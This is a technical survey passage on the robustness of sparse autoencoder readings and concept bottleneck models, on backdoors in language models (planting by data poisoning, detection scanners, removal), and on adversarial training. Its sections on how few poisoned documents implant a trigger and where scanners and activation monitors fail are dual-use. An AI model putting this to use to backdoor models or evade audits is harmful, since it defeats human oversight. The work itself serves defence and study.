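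A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network attached to one layer of a larger one. It takes the layer's activations $h$ and computes

$$z = \phi(W_{enc}\,h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat h = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

The encoder gives every feature a score, and φ sets most of the scores to zero. A ReLU removes the negative ones, TopK keeps only the $k$ highest, and JumpReLU removes any score below a threshold learned for that feature. The decoder then rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of directions, one for each feature still active. Training favours accurate reconstructions that use few features. The list $z$ is much longer than $h$ (one SAE for the language model GPT-2 has 24,576 features for 768 activations), so features that share dimensions in the model can have separate entries in the list.

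A second language model usually names the features by summarising what the texts that activate each one have in common. A convincing name is weak evidence that the feature matters in the model's computation. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) cites earlier work in which descriptions of SAE features scored about the same whether the SAEs were trained on randomly initialised language models or on trained ones.

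A concept bottleneck model has two stages:

$$c = f(x), \qquad s = Wc + b$$

People choose a fixed set of concepts and label the training pictures with them. The network $f$ estimates how far each concept applies to the picture $x$, on a scale from 0 to 1. A simple classifier, usually linear, then computes the class scores $s$ from these estimates alone.

Removing an SAE leaves the network's answers unchanged, so an SAE can give a wrong reading of a network that is working properly. In a bottleneck model, the classifier computes its answer from the reading $c$, so if $c$ wrongly includes "straight beak", the classifier uses that error in its answer.

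### Similar inputs, similar concepts

Li and colleagues define the robustness of a reading in two directions. Inputs with similar meanings should activate similar features, and inputs with unrelated meanings should activate different ones. If $d_c$ is the difference in meaning between two inputs and $d_z$ the difference between their readings, the SAE fails on that pair when

$$d_c < \varepsilon_c \ \text{ and } \ d_z > \delta_z, \qquad \text{or} \qquad d_c > \delta_c \ \text{ and } \ d_z < \varepsilon_z$$

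The four thresholds define what counts as similar and what counts as unrelated. The requirement about unrelated inputs rules out an SAE that produces the same list for every text.

To compare two readings, they take the $k$ most active features of each, $I_k(z)$ and $I_k(z')$, and calculate the share that appears in both:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|I_k(z) \cap I_k(z')|}{k}, \qquad d_z = 1 - \text{overlap}$$

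Suppose the top five features for a headline are "retail", "decline", "month", "money" and "company results", and after a small edit they are "decline", "month", "military", "sport" and "injury". Two of the original five remain, so the overlap is 0.4. Other work, including the tests of CLIP's maps, divides by the number of distinct features across both lists. This gives the Jaccard index, which here is 2/8, or 0.25, so the same change looks worse.

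Both measures are crude. A feature that drops from fifth place to sixth counts as lost, just like one that disappears, and replacing "profit" with the near-duplicate "earnings" counts as a complete change.

### One changed token

Li and colleagues tested SAEs for Gemma 2 (in two sizes) and Llama 3 8B on four datasets: harmful and harmless requests, business and sports headlines, positive and negative film reviews, and sentences about the arts and the sciences. For each combination of dataset, model and SAE, they chose 200 pairs of unrelated texts whose readings overlapped by less than 30% (35% for the smallest model). They then changed a single token, at each possible position in turn, and averaged the results.

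Attacks meant to make a reading resemble that of the unrelated text nearly doubled its overlap with that text's reading. Attacks meant only to change the reading reduced its overlap with the original to between 20% and 30%, about as low as the overlap between the unrelated texts. The table shows the overlap percentages for one successful example of each kind of attack from every dataset.

| Dataset | Overlap with unrelated text, before | Overlap with unrelated text, after | Overlap with original, after a separate attack |
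|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 28.7 | 57.9 | 20.2 |
| Headlines | 27.1 | 61.3 | 23.8 |
| Film reviews | 29.2 | 67.3 | 18.3 |
| Arts and sciences | 28.0 | 54.5 | 17.6 |

Single features were also easy to manipulate. The researchers could switch on or off more than 60% of the features they selected, and about 90% when the goal was to switch them off. They consistently failed only when they tried to switch on the features with the lowest scores, many of which probably never respond to anything.

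However, changing one token can change a text's meaning. Changing "sales" to "defenses" in the headline "Federated sales decline in August" moved its reading towards that of a sports headline. A person might also think of sport when they see "defenses", so part of that shift is arguably correct.

A milder test largely avoids this problem. The researchers asked another language model to replace one word in each text with a synonym, in 50 different ways, without trying to do damage. On average, between 66% and 73% of the top features remained, so ordinary rewording replaces almost a third of the list. But it never switched the individual features the researchers had selected, which were the most and least active ones, so the top of the list seems much steadier than the rest.

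### Did the SAE move, or the model?

To separate the two, Li and colleagues trained a linear probe on each model's own activations to detect one broad property of the text, such as whether a headline was about business. Every probe was at least 90% accurate on the original texts. They then ran each probe on 600 altered texts and measured how much more often it missed the property. The increase was zero in four of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, and 4.5 percentage points at most. The activations still encoded the broad property after the SAE's list had changed.

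This is good evidence that the SAE exaggerates the change, but it doesn't establish that the model's activations hardly moved. A probe for "business" can't show whether the finer concepts that make up most of an SAE's list stayed the same. The probes also held up against changes aimed at something else, whereas monitors that read activations have failed under optimisation pressure.

### What a guarantee can establish

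As with robust accuracy, an attack gives only an upper bound on stability, because the search may have missed something worse. A guarantee needs a lower bound as well:

$$\underline{J} \le J^* \le \overline{J}$$

Here $J^*$ is the true worst-case Jaccard index, $\overline{J}$ is an upper bound from an attack, and $\underline{J}$ is a lower bound from a proof. Ladner and Althoff calculated both bounds using the 20 most active features. The table gives their upper bounds for SAEs on five language models, averaged over the layers. The columns show results for replacing one word with a synonym, replacing every content word before the word under study, and having a language model rephrase the sentence.

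| Model | One synonym | All synonyms | Rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

An index of 0.78 corresponds to keeping about 17 or 18 of the 20 features, and 0.37 to keeping about 11. The reductions of 73% and 95% that the paper emphasises come from the worst layer of GPT-2, the least stable model in the table. For Gemma 2 2B, the corresponding reductions are 38% and 67%.

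These figures also come from attacks on activations, not on real sentences. For each sentence, Ladner and Althoff recorded the activations that its paraphrases produced, drew the smallest box that contained them all, and let the attack choose any point in the box. Most of these points probably match no possible sentence. In their main illustration, a reading of the word "culture" loses all its biological features, but the activations that cause this are a point in the box, not a real sentence's activations. The upper bounds therefore apply to the box, and real paraphrases may be more stable. A lower bound for the box also holds for the recorded paraphrases, because they lie inside it.

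The proof of the lower bound is simple. Each feature's score is a weighted sum of the activations, so its lowest and highest values in the box are easy to calculate. A feature is certain to stay in the top $K$ if fewer than $K$ others can reach its lowest score. Take $K = 2$ and four features with these ranges:

| Feature | Lowest score | Highest score | Others that can reach its lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
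| A | 5 | 7 | B |
| B | 3 | 6 | A, C |
| C | 1 | 4 | A, B, D |
| D | 0 | 2 | A, B, C |

If A and B are the top two at the start, only A is certain to stay. When $S$ are certain to stay, the Jaccard index can't fall below $S/(2K - S)$, which is 1/3 here. The method is conservative, since B might never be at its lowest when C is at its highest.

For GPT-2's sixth layer, the proof covered only two or three of the top 20 features, even after the researchers retrained the SAE to be more stable. The guaranteed index is therefore between 0.05 and 0.08, too low for an auditor to rely on.

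Their other guarantee concerns the reconstruction. For every point $h$ in the box, they prove that

$$\|h - \mathrm{SAE}(h)\|_\infty \le \delta$$

so the SAE's version of the activations is never off by more than δ in any coordinate. They need this because a stable reading may still fail to describe the model. The gap grew in later layers. The attacks found larger errors there too, so the growth isn't just a product of cautious proofs. Retraining with the proof method built into the loss cut the bound at the sixth layer by about 90%, and the average number of active features fell from 74 to 14.

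The bounds were still loose after retraining, typically about 50 for a box that typically extended only 0.69 from its centre. The certificates also treat each layer separately, and they don't establish that a feature's name is right or that the SAE has a feature for everything that matters. Ladner and Althoff acknowledge that an unsafe concept with no feature of its own would go unobserved.

### Decisions that pass through concepts

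In a bottleneck model with a linear classifier, one can calculate how much the concepts must change before the answer does. If the model currently prefers class $y$, the shortest change that brings class $t$ level with it has length

$$\rho = \frac{s_y - s_t}{\|w_y - w_t\|}$$

where $w_y$ and $w_t$ are the two classes' rows of $W$. Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, applied this idea in May 2026 to a model that distinguishes 15 species of birds by 312 attributes. The average change needed was 0.46. Spread evenly, that moves each attribute by about 0.026 on its scale from 0 to 1, which few people checking the list would notice.

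An attacker who can only alter the picture still has to find a picture that produces those concepts. If $f$ can magnify a change by a factor of at most $L$, the change to the picture must be at least $\rho/L$ long. Robustness to changes in the concepts therefore implies some robustness to changes in the pixels, but the guarantee is weak if $L$ is large, as it can be in deep networks.

Sridhar's defence, SPECTRA, adds a term to the training loss that rewards a larger ρ. The table gives some of the results.

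| Weight of the added term | Accuracy (%) | Average concept change needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.2 | 0.46 |
| 0.004 | 77.3 | 0.58 |
| 0.079 | 70.7 | 1.97 |
| 0.083 | 70.2 | 14.30 |
| 0.100 | 61.6 | 4,249.58 |

The abstract reports that the required change increased from 0.46 to over 4,200 with accuracy preserved to within 2.2%, but the table shows that these results come from two different models. The model that requires a change of over 4,200 lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy, and the one that kept its accuracy requires a change of 14.3.

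The largest figure can't be a true minimum. With 312 concepts between 0 and 1, no two concept lists can be further apart than √312, or about 17.7. A model that is right 61.6% of the time on 15 species must give different answers for different birds, so an attacker can always change its answer for one bird by substituting the concepts of a bird that gets a different answer, a change of at most 17.7. The error may come from one of the paper's two formulas, which finds a change that leaves every other class behind the target by exactly the same small amount. An attacker doesn't need to meet such a strict condition. Even 14.3 would mean completely reversing about 204 of the 312 concepts. The rise from 0.46 to 1.97, in exchange for 1.5 points of accuracy, is at least possible, but the same formula may have inflated it. The safer conclusion from this paper is that the baseline model is vulnerable.

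Earlier studies disagreed about whether bottlenecks make networks easier or harder to fool. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared bottleneck models with ordinary classifiers built on the same network, using an image generator that let them change either the latent code or individual concepts. Under deliberate attack, the bottleneck models were more resistant than the ordinary classifiers to changes in the latent code but less resistant to changes in the concepts. The earlier studies may therefore have disagreed because they tested different kinds of changes.

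Random changes gave a less clear result. On birds, the bottleneck model changed its answer more often than the ordinary classifier at every strength tested, but after correcting for multiple comparisons, only the difference for five flipped concepts was significant. The best predictor of a changed answer was how far the model's own concept estimates moved. The number of concepts flipped was a poorer predictor, presumably because the classifier makes little use of many of them. All the pictures came from generators, and photographs might give different results.

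### When a changed reading is right

As with attribution maps, the main objection to all these tests is that the model may really have changed its computation, in which case the changed reading is correct. In bottleneck models, the classifier by design makes its decision from the concepts in the reading, so the reading is faithful to the decision even when it is wrong about what the image shows.

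Some evidence supports the objection for SAEs. GPT-2 changed its next-token prediction for 21% of the paraphrases that replaced a single word with a synonym, so Ladner and Althoff attribute part of the instability they found to the model's own fragility.

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) make a similar case for image classifiers in *Concept-SAE*. Their tool estimates whether chosen concepts, such as "beard", are present at a given layer. Adversarial images shifted these estimates, which the researchers interpret as an accurate record of where the attack had disturbed the classifier. Editing the estimates and feeding the result back into the network corrected some mistakes, so the concepts did affect the network's answers. Retraining any single layer on adversarial images raised accuracy on such images and reduced the shift, but the sizes of the two changes were not closely related. In a ResNet-18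 trained on faces, retraining layer 17 raised accuracy more than retraining any other single layer, from 39.8% to 68.1%, but the shift there only fell from 0.109 to 0.106.

A reading can also be faithful to the model and still look wrong to a person. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, measured how similar words are by the overlap of their active SAE features. This overlap matched the model's measure of similarity more closely than it matched human judgements, and it had almost no correlation with people's views on which birds or tools are typical. They also added adjectives to nouns, and found that some of the features active for "shovel" disappeared when "yellow" came before it, even though a yellow shovel is still a shovel. The SAE reading is still faithful if the model represents the noun differently in that context.

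The objection can't explain why two SAEs disagree about the same model. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites a comparison in which two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, differing only in their random starting point, shared about 30% of their features. The model was identical, so the difference must come from the SAEs. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) offers a partial defence, since groups of features tend to span the same regions of activation space in every run even when the individual features differ. But an auditor reads the names of individual features, which vary between runs.

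A change in the list of features is poor evidence, on its own, that the model has changed, and the synonym results suggest that much of the change is noise from the SAE. An auditor can also check whether the model's answers changed, whether a second SAE shows the same change, and whether editing the affected feature alters the output.

### Steadier readings

Much of the instability in TopK SAEs comes from the cutoff, which keeps only the $k$ highest-scoring features. Suppose $k$ is 3 and the four highest scores are 4.0, 3.2, 2.01 and 2.00. A paraphrase that lowers the third score by 0.02 removes that feature from the reading, although the evidence for it has hardly changed. Bolik and colleagues also point out that a TopK SAE with all $k$ places taken can't add a "yellow" feature without dropping another.

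*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature that is active for a text stays active for a paraphrase. In GPT-2, the features closest to the activation cutoff became inactive 94.1% of the time, and those furthest above it 0.6% of the time. Common features were stable. For rare features, the chance of staying active fell from 0.645 when the SAE allowed 32 active features at once to 0.591 with 64 and 0.497 with 128, while dictionary size made almost no difference. Allowing more active features also made the reconstruction more accurate, so a developer who judges an SAE only by its reconstruction error would choose the less reliable one.

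They address this by training the SAE on pairs of paraphrases, so that a feature active for one still ranks above its closest competitors for the other. This raised the figure for rare features by 8.83 percentage points on new texts, with little effect on reconstruction. An easier precaution would be to show each feature's distance from the cutoff next to its name, so that an auditor can discount borderline features.

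The choice of φ affects how well training runs agree. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, SAEs that used a ReLU and a penalty on total activation were substantially more stable than TopK SAEs with similar numbers of active features, but accounted for less of the variation in the activations. This trade-off may be avoidable, because small changes to the design and training of TopK SAEs improved both stability and reconstruction in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026).

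Training the model adversarially may also help. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* reported that SAEs reconstruct the activations of adversarially trained image classifiers more accurately. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) reported a similar result for language models. Explaining 90% of the measured contributions to one grammatical task took 341 to 363 SAE features in an ordinary model and 262 to 280 in an adversarially trained one. A shorter list is easier for a person to check, but the features on it may still change when the wording changes.

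## Behaviour hidden until a trigger appears

Concept readings and attribution maps describe a network's response to one input at a time, so they can't expose behaviour that appears only on inputs nobody has tried. A backdoor is behaviour of this kind that someone has planted. The network works normally until an input contains a chosen trigger, such as a phrase, a writing style or a few coloured pixels. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define it for a language model with parameters θ as

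$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $T$ is the trigger, $p^b$ the model's normal behaviour and $p^t$ the behaviour the attacker wants. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by data poisoning, which means adding training examples that link the trigger to $p^t$. Measuring accuracy on ordinary test data is a poor way to detect a backdoor, because a good backdoor leaves that accuracy unchanged.

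### Triggers that nobody planted

An adversarial example exploits a weakness that no one planted, and the attacker usually computes a new perturbation for each input. A backdoor attacker instead chooses a trigger in advance, and it works on nearly any input. Defending against one attack only partly protects against the other. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) points out that a network that withstands every change within a budget ε also withstands any trigger within that budget, but covering a trigger that can set a single pixel to any colour requires a very large ε. False associations also arise without an attacker, like the one between traffic lights and flies that the copy/paste tests exposed.

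CLIP's response to dollar signs is harder to classify. Adding a fixed string of them to a picture of a dog made CLIP label it a piggy bank, as a planted trigger would, but CLIP apparently learned the association from ordinary captioned pictures. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) calls such a weakness a natural backdoor, meaning that one fixed change makes a network trained on clean data put inputs in a different class, while people still see the original class. The researchers found patches that had this effect on a standard image classifier, and similar triggers for a language model they had downloaded.

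A natural backdoor differs from a planted one in how it arose. Suppose every horse photograph in a dataset has a small mark in one corner. The trained network would be the same whether a photographer or an attacker added the mark. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) showed that without assumptions about the structure of the data, no method can distinguish a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature. Their detector assumes that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data.

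Natural backdoors make false alarms harder to count, because a scanner that flags one has found a real danger even though no attacker planted it. Other false alarms are less useful. *DISTIL* (Mirzaei et al., 2025) reports that methods that try to reconstruct a trigger for an image classifier often produce ordinary adversarial noise, and so flag clean models.

### What poisoned training changes inside

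In poisoned data the trigger predicts the attacker's label almost perfectly, so the network develops a direction in activation space that the trigger activates and the output depends on. One way to estimate it is to average the change that the trigger causes at layer $\ell$ over a set of inputs $D$:

$$\mathrm{TAC}_\ell(t) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \left[h_\ell(g(x,t)) - h_\ell(x)\right]$$

where $g(x,t)$ is the input $x$ with trigger $t$ applied.

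Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, found that several features together produce the backdoor behaviour they studied. They used Gaperon, a family of English–French language models with harmless backdoors that make an English text continue in French or German after a fixed phrase. They trained SAEs on the activations and looked for features that distinguished triggered texts from translation requests and ordinary text. Then they removed each candidate feature, or added it to texts without the trigger, to see whether the language changed.

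In the model with 8 billion parameters, many features identified the trigger almost perfectly, but few controlled the behaviour. Those few were in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. In the best French run, removing the selected features cut the share of triggered texts that continued in French from 82% to 3%, and adding one feature to untriggered texts made 89% of them switch to French. A feature from an attention block identified the trigger perfectly, but removing it had no effect and adding it produced French only 1% of the time. Features near the output only tracked the language already chosen. Deleting the feature that best identifies the trigger may therefore leave the backdoor working.

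The edit that worked, removing the trigger's feature, probably also erased most of the other information at that position, because that SAE kept only about one feature active per token. Antoun and colleagues also tried SAEs trained without any triggered text, to approximate an audit by someone who doesn't know the trigger. Some features were still good detectors, but picking them out of tens of thousands required triggered texts, which such an auditor wouldn't have.

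Backdoors also seem to reuse directions that the model already has. Gaperon's triggers redirect the mechanism it normally uses to choose a language. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) studied backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests, and found that the trigger moves the activations for a harmful request towards those for a harmless one.

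### Spectral signatures

A defender who has the training data can look for the trigger's direction without knowing the trigger. Tran and colleagues introduced the standard method in 2018. Suppose a fraction ε of the examples with one label are poisoned (ε is not a perturbation budget here). Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the average activations of the clean and poisoned examples, and let $\Sigma_D$ and $\Sigma_W$ be the covariances of the two groups, which describe how far each spreads in every direction. The covariance of the mixture is

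$$\Sigma_F = (1-\varepsilon)\Sigma_D + \varepsilon\Sigma_W + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta\Delta^\top$$

The last term adds variance along $\Delta$ alone. If neither group has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction, and

$$\|\Delta\|_2^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

then the direction of greatest variance, $v$, lies close enough to $\Delta$ to separate nearly all of the two groups. Each example gets the outlier score

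$$\tau_i = \left((h(x_i) - \bar h) \cdot v\right)^2$$

where $\bar h$ is the average over all examples with that label.

With σ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the two averages must be at least 7.7 apart. At that distance, the gap adds a variance of 5.4 along $\Delta$, while ordinary variation contributes at most 1 in any direction. The overall average lies a tenth of the way from the clean group to the poisoned one, so the squared distance from it along $\Delta$ is 0.6 for the centre of the clean group and 48.6 for the centre of the poisoned group. Under this condition, a smaller share of poison needs a larger gap to be visible.

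The defender trains a network, scores each training example using the network's learned features, discards the highest-scoring examples and trains again. Before this cleaning, the networks in the 16 main runs on CIFAR-10 gave the attacker's label to between 74% and 99.9% of triggered pictures. Afterwards the rate was never more than 0.8 percentage points above that of a network trained on clean data, although in the worst case 57 of 250 poisoned pictures remained in the training set. Scoring the raw pixels in the same way failed, because the trigger stands out enough only after training amplifies it.

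The spectral signatures method discards some clean examples by design, because it removes 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned examples the defender expects. With 500 poisoned pictures in one class, the published algorithm discards 750 from each of the ten classes, and at least 7,000 of those 7,500 are clean. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 still stayed between 92% and 93%, so losing the clean pictures did little harm there. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) still uses the method in federated learning, where each participant checks its own data.

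### How much poison a language model needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker must control some percentage of the training text, which would make large models hard to poison. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added to the training text 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger.

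A hundred poisoned documents were too few to implant the hidden behaviour, but 250 were enough for every model size tested. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text and 0.0035% of the smallest's. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the researchers fine-tuned finished models to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Limiting the proportion of untrusted text therefore gives little protection as datasets grow.

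The figure of 250 applies to one simple behaviour, and extending it to models well above 13 billion parameters is an extrapolation. Antoun and colleagues couldn't reliably trigger a backdoor in the Apertus models, whose training text contained 50 poisoned conversations, each repeated twice. This is consistent with the lower end.

### Scanning a finished model

Someone who downloads a model usually has no training data to check. For a classifier, a scanner can instead search for a small change that pushes every input into one class. Shen, Cheng and colleagues, who built a scanner called BAIT, explain that this search is much harder for language models because the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length.

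Bullwinkel and colleagues, at Microsoft, narrowed the search by using the fact that poisoned models tend to memorise their poisoning examples. Their scanner prompts the model with the formatting that normally precedes a user's message, collects 510 outputs and extracts the strings that recur. It then places each candidate $x$ before a set of ordinary prompts $P$ and calculates

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \left[\gamma L_{attn}(x,p) + \delta L_{ent}(x,p) + \zeta L_{div}(x,p)\right]$$

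The first term is low if the model processes the candidate almost separately from the prompt, the second is low if the output becomes unusually predictable, and the third is low if the output differs from the normal answer. The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each term counts. The scanner tests the ten best candidates and reports a backdoor if one of them changes the model's behaviour enough.

Recovering the exact trigger isn't necessary, since parts of it often activate the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

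The scanner found 36 of 41 models trained to repeat one hostile sentence, and five of six trained to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The table compares its detection rates for the hostile sentence, in percent, with those of two earlier scanners. Of the three, only ICLScan has to be given the attacker's target.

| Model family | Poisoned models | BAIT | ICLScan | Bullwinkel and colleagues |
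|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | did not finish | 67 | 83 |
| Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 43 | 0 | 67 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92 | 33 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 77 | 42 | 83 |

(BAIT's percentages correspond to fractions of 7 and 13 models, not 6 and 12, so the comparison may not be exact.)

These numbers may not hold for other backdoors. The 41 models all have the same trigger and the same output, so they test only one backdoor. For insecure code, the last step measured how many vulnerabilities the model wrote, a test designed by someone who knew what to look for. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner needs the model's weights, works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and may miss other types of backdoor.

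Finding no false alarms in 13 models is also compatible with a true false alarm rate as high as 21%, at 95% confidence. Even a 1% rate would be a problem for a public repository. If one model in 1,000 were poisoned, more than nine in ten alarms from a scanner with an 88% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate would be false.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of memorisation in a backdoor that responds to the meaning of a prompt. Their own method doesn't depend on it. They train a second, presumably clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts rarely touch the hidden behaviour, so the copy doesn't learn it, and the remaining difference is large near the trigger:

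$$s(x) = \sum_\ell \left\|h_\ell^{copy}(x) - h_\ell^{suspect}(x)\right\|_2$$

They ranked 518 groups of prompts this way for eight backdoored models. On a scale where 1 means the most relevant groups come first, the rankings scored between 0.40 and 0.91, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for random orders. The prompts included a few groups that the researchers had chosen for being close to a trigger, which helps the method. Some groups would rank highest even for a clean model, so the scores don't measure how often the method detects backdoors or raises false alarms. A person still has to read the highest-ranked prompts and judge whether they reveal anything.

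### Removal by further training

A repaired model should answer a triggered prompt as if the trigger weren't there. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) writes this as

$$p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid \tau(x)) \approx p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$$

where θ′ are the repaired weights and τ inserts the trigger, with the further condition that ordinary behaviour stays the same. The study assumes that the defender knows the trigger. Without it, the obvious remedy is more training on good data, which is unreliable. Anthropic found in earlier work that safety training failed to remove such backdoors. Souly and colleagues saw further clean training weaken theirs, but only slowly.

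Training a model to ignore one known trigger can also suppress backdoors with other triggers. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied eight backdoors in six models, removing one at a time by training the model on the trigger followed by normal text. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, as did removing the backdoors that switched the output to capitals or to lower case. The same 20 training steps on clean text alone suppressed none of the backdoors, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the effect. The effect was strongest when two removals changed the activations in similar ways.

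The exceptions were two backdoors that made the model output a fixed sentence. Removing backdoors of the other types left both working almost every time.

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, used this kind of transfer as a defence. The defender plants a backdoor with a known trigger and then trains the model to ignore it, in the hope that this also removes any unknown backdoor. They tested the method on backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests. In the middle and later layers, the changes that two backdoors' triggers caused in the model's activations had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0 if the triggers were of the same type, and 0.6 to 0.8 if they were of different types, such as a word and a writing style. Some of this similarity may only reflect similar outputs. The method substantially reduced the success of the unknown backdoors while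 keeping the models useful, but the defender has to guess what the attacker wants. The fixed sentences that survived in Bouger and colleagues' models suggest that a wrong guess could leave the backdoor in place.

### Removal without detection

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can detect certain backdoors.

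Attackers who can only contribute labelled training examples are more limited. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if training on such examples can install a rule for recognising triggers, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training. In four language models, attackers installed a learnable secret rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When training couldn't learn the rule, neither side did better than guessing. The result doesn't solve detection, because the defender must already have representative examples of the trigger.

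A defender may be able to neutralise a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, use ideas related to random self-reducibility, a property of functions whose value at any given input can be calculated from their values at random inputs. Suppose a model should compute $f(x)$, the remainder when $3x$ is divided by 101, but a backdoor makes it return 50 instead of 21 when $x = 7$. To find $f(7)$, the defender picks a random number, say 40, and asks the model for $f(47)$ and $f(40)$. The answers are 40 and 19, and their difference is 21, the correct value. Only two of the 101 possible random numbers would make the defender query the trigger itself, and the defender can guard against this by repeating the calculation with new random numbers and taking the most common answer.

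The trick works because the true answers follow a known pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues' guarantee for removing every backdoor from a model likewise requires the correct labels to be close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, roughly one in which a few simple wave patterns account for much of the function. Their method needs only the model's answers, not its weights. But nobody knows a comparable rule for photographs or conversations, where adding a random input to the original produces nonsense. Retraining with a dummy backdoor needs no such rule and also works without finding the trigger, but there is no proof that it removes the real backdoor, and a defender who doesn't know the real trigger can't test whether it did.

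## Training networks to resist manipulation

Planting a dummy backdoor and then training the model to ignore it is one version of a more general method of attacking a network during training and correcting its mistakes. In adversarial training, the most widely studied defence against adversarial examples, the attacks are small input perturbations chosen to maximise the loss.

### One training step

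Adversarial training looks for weights θ that keep the loss low even for the worst perturbation within the budget:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\left(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\right)\right]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which PGD approximates, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the results. Each training step has four parts:

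1. Take a batch of pictures and add a random perturbation within the budget to each.
2. Run PGD with the weights fixed, to raise the loss on each picture.
3. Calculate the loss on the perturbed pictures, still using their correct labels.
4. Change the weights slightly to lower that loss.

Adversarial training needs new perturbations for each batch because the weights change after every update. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used ten PGD steps of 2/255 for a perturbation budget of 8/255 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They estimated that such a training step takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

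In the earlier example, a classifier tells cats from dogs by ear shape and a faint texture. Suppose it is linear, starts with a weight of 1 on ear shape and 10 on the texture, and labels an animal "cat" when the score is positive. A typical cat, with ear shape 1 and texture 0.1, scores 2. An attacker who can change each measurement by 0.2 lowers them to 0.8 and −0.1, so the score falls to −0.2 and the classifier labels the cat "dog". With cross-entropy loss and a learning rate of 1, one training step on the attacked cat raises the weight on ear shape to 1.44 and lowers the weight on the texture to 9.95. Under the same attack, the cat now scores 0.16, so the classifier labels it "cat". A training step on the unaltered cat would have raised both weights.

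A popular variant called TRADES trains on the normal and the perturbed picture together:

$$L_{\text{TRADES}} = L\left(f_\theta(x),\, y\right) + \beta\, D\left(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\right)$$

The second term measures how much the perturbation changes the class probabilities, and a larger β gives more priority to robustness. Bartoldson and colleagues set β to 5.

Training for longer can make a network less robust. Accuracy on attacked test pictures often peaks just after the first reduction in the learning rate and then falls significantly, which researchers call robust overfitting. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) demonstrates this with a ResNet-18. More data helps, so the strongest methods add millions of pictures from image generators to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures.

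### Where robust accuracy stands

The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks hardened classifiers by robust accuracy, which is their accuracy under AutoAttack. AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that includes modified versions of PGD. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* analysed all 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Dataset and budget | Models | Average, normal | Average, robust | Most robust model, normal | Most robust model, robust |
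|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49 | 53.44 | 93.6 | 75.28 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 0.5 | 20 | 91.79 | 76.36 | 95.51 | 87.28 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61 | 32.12 | 75.13 | 44.78 |
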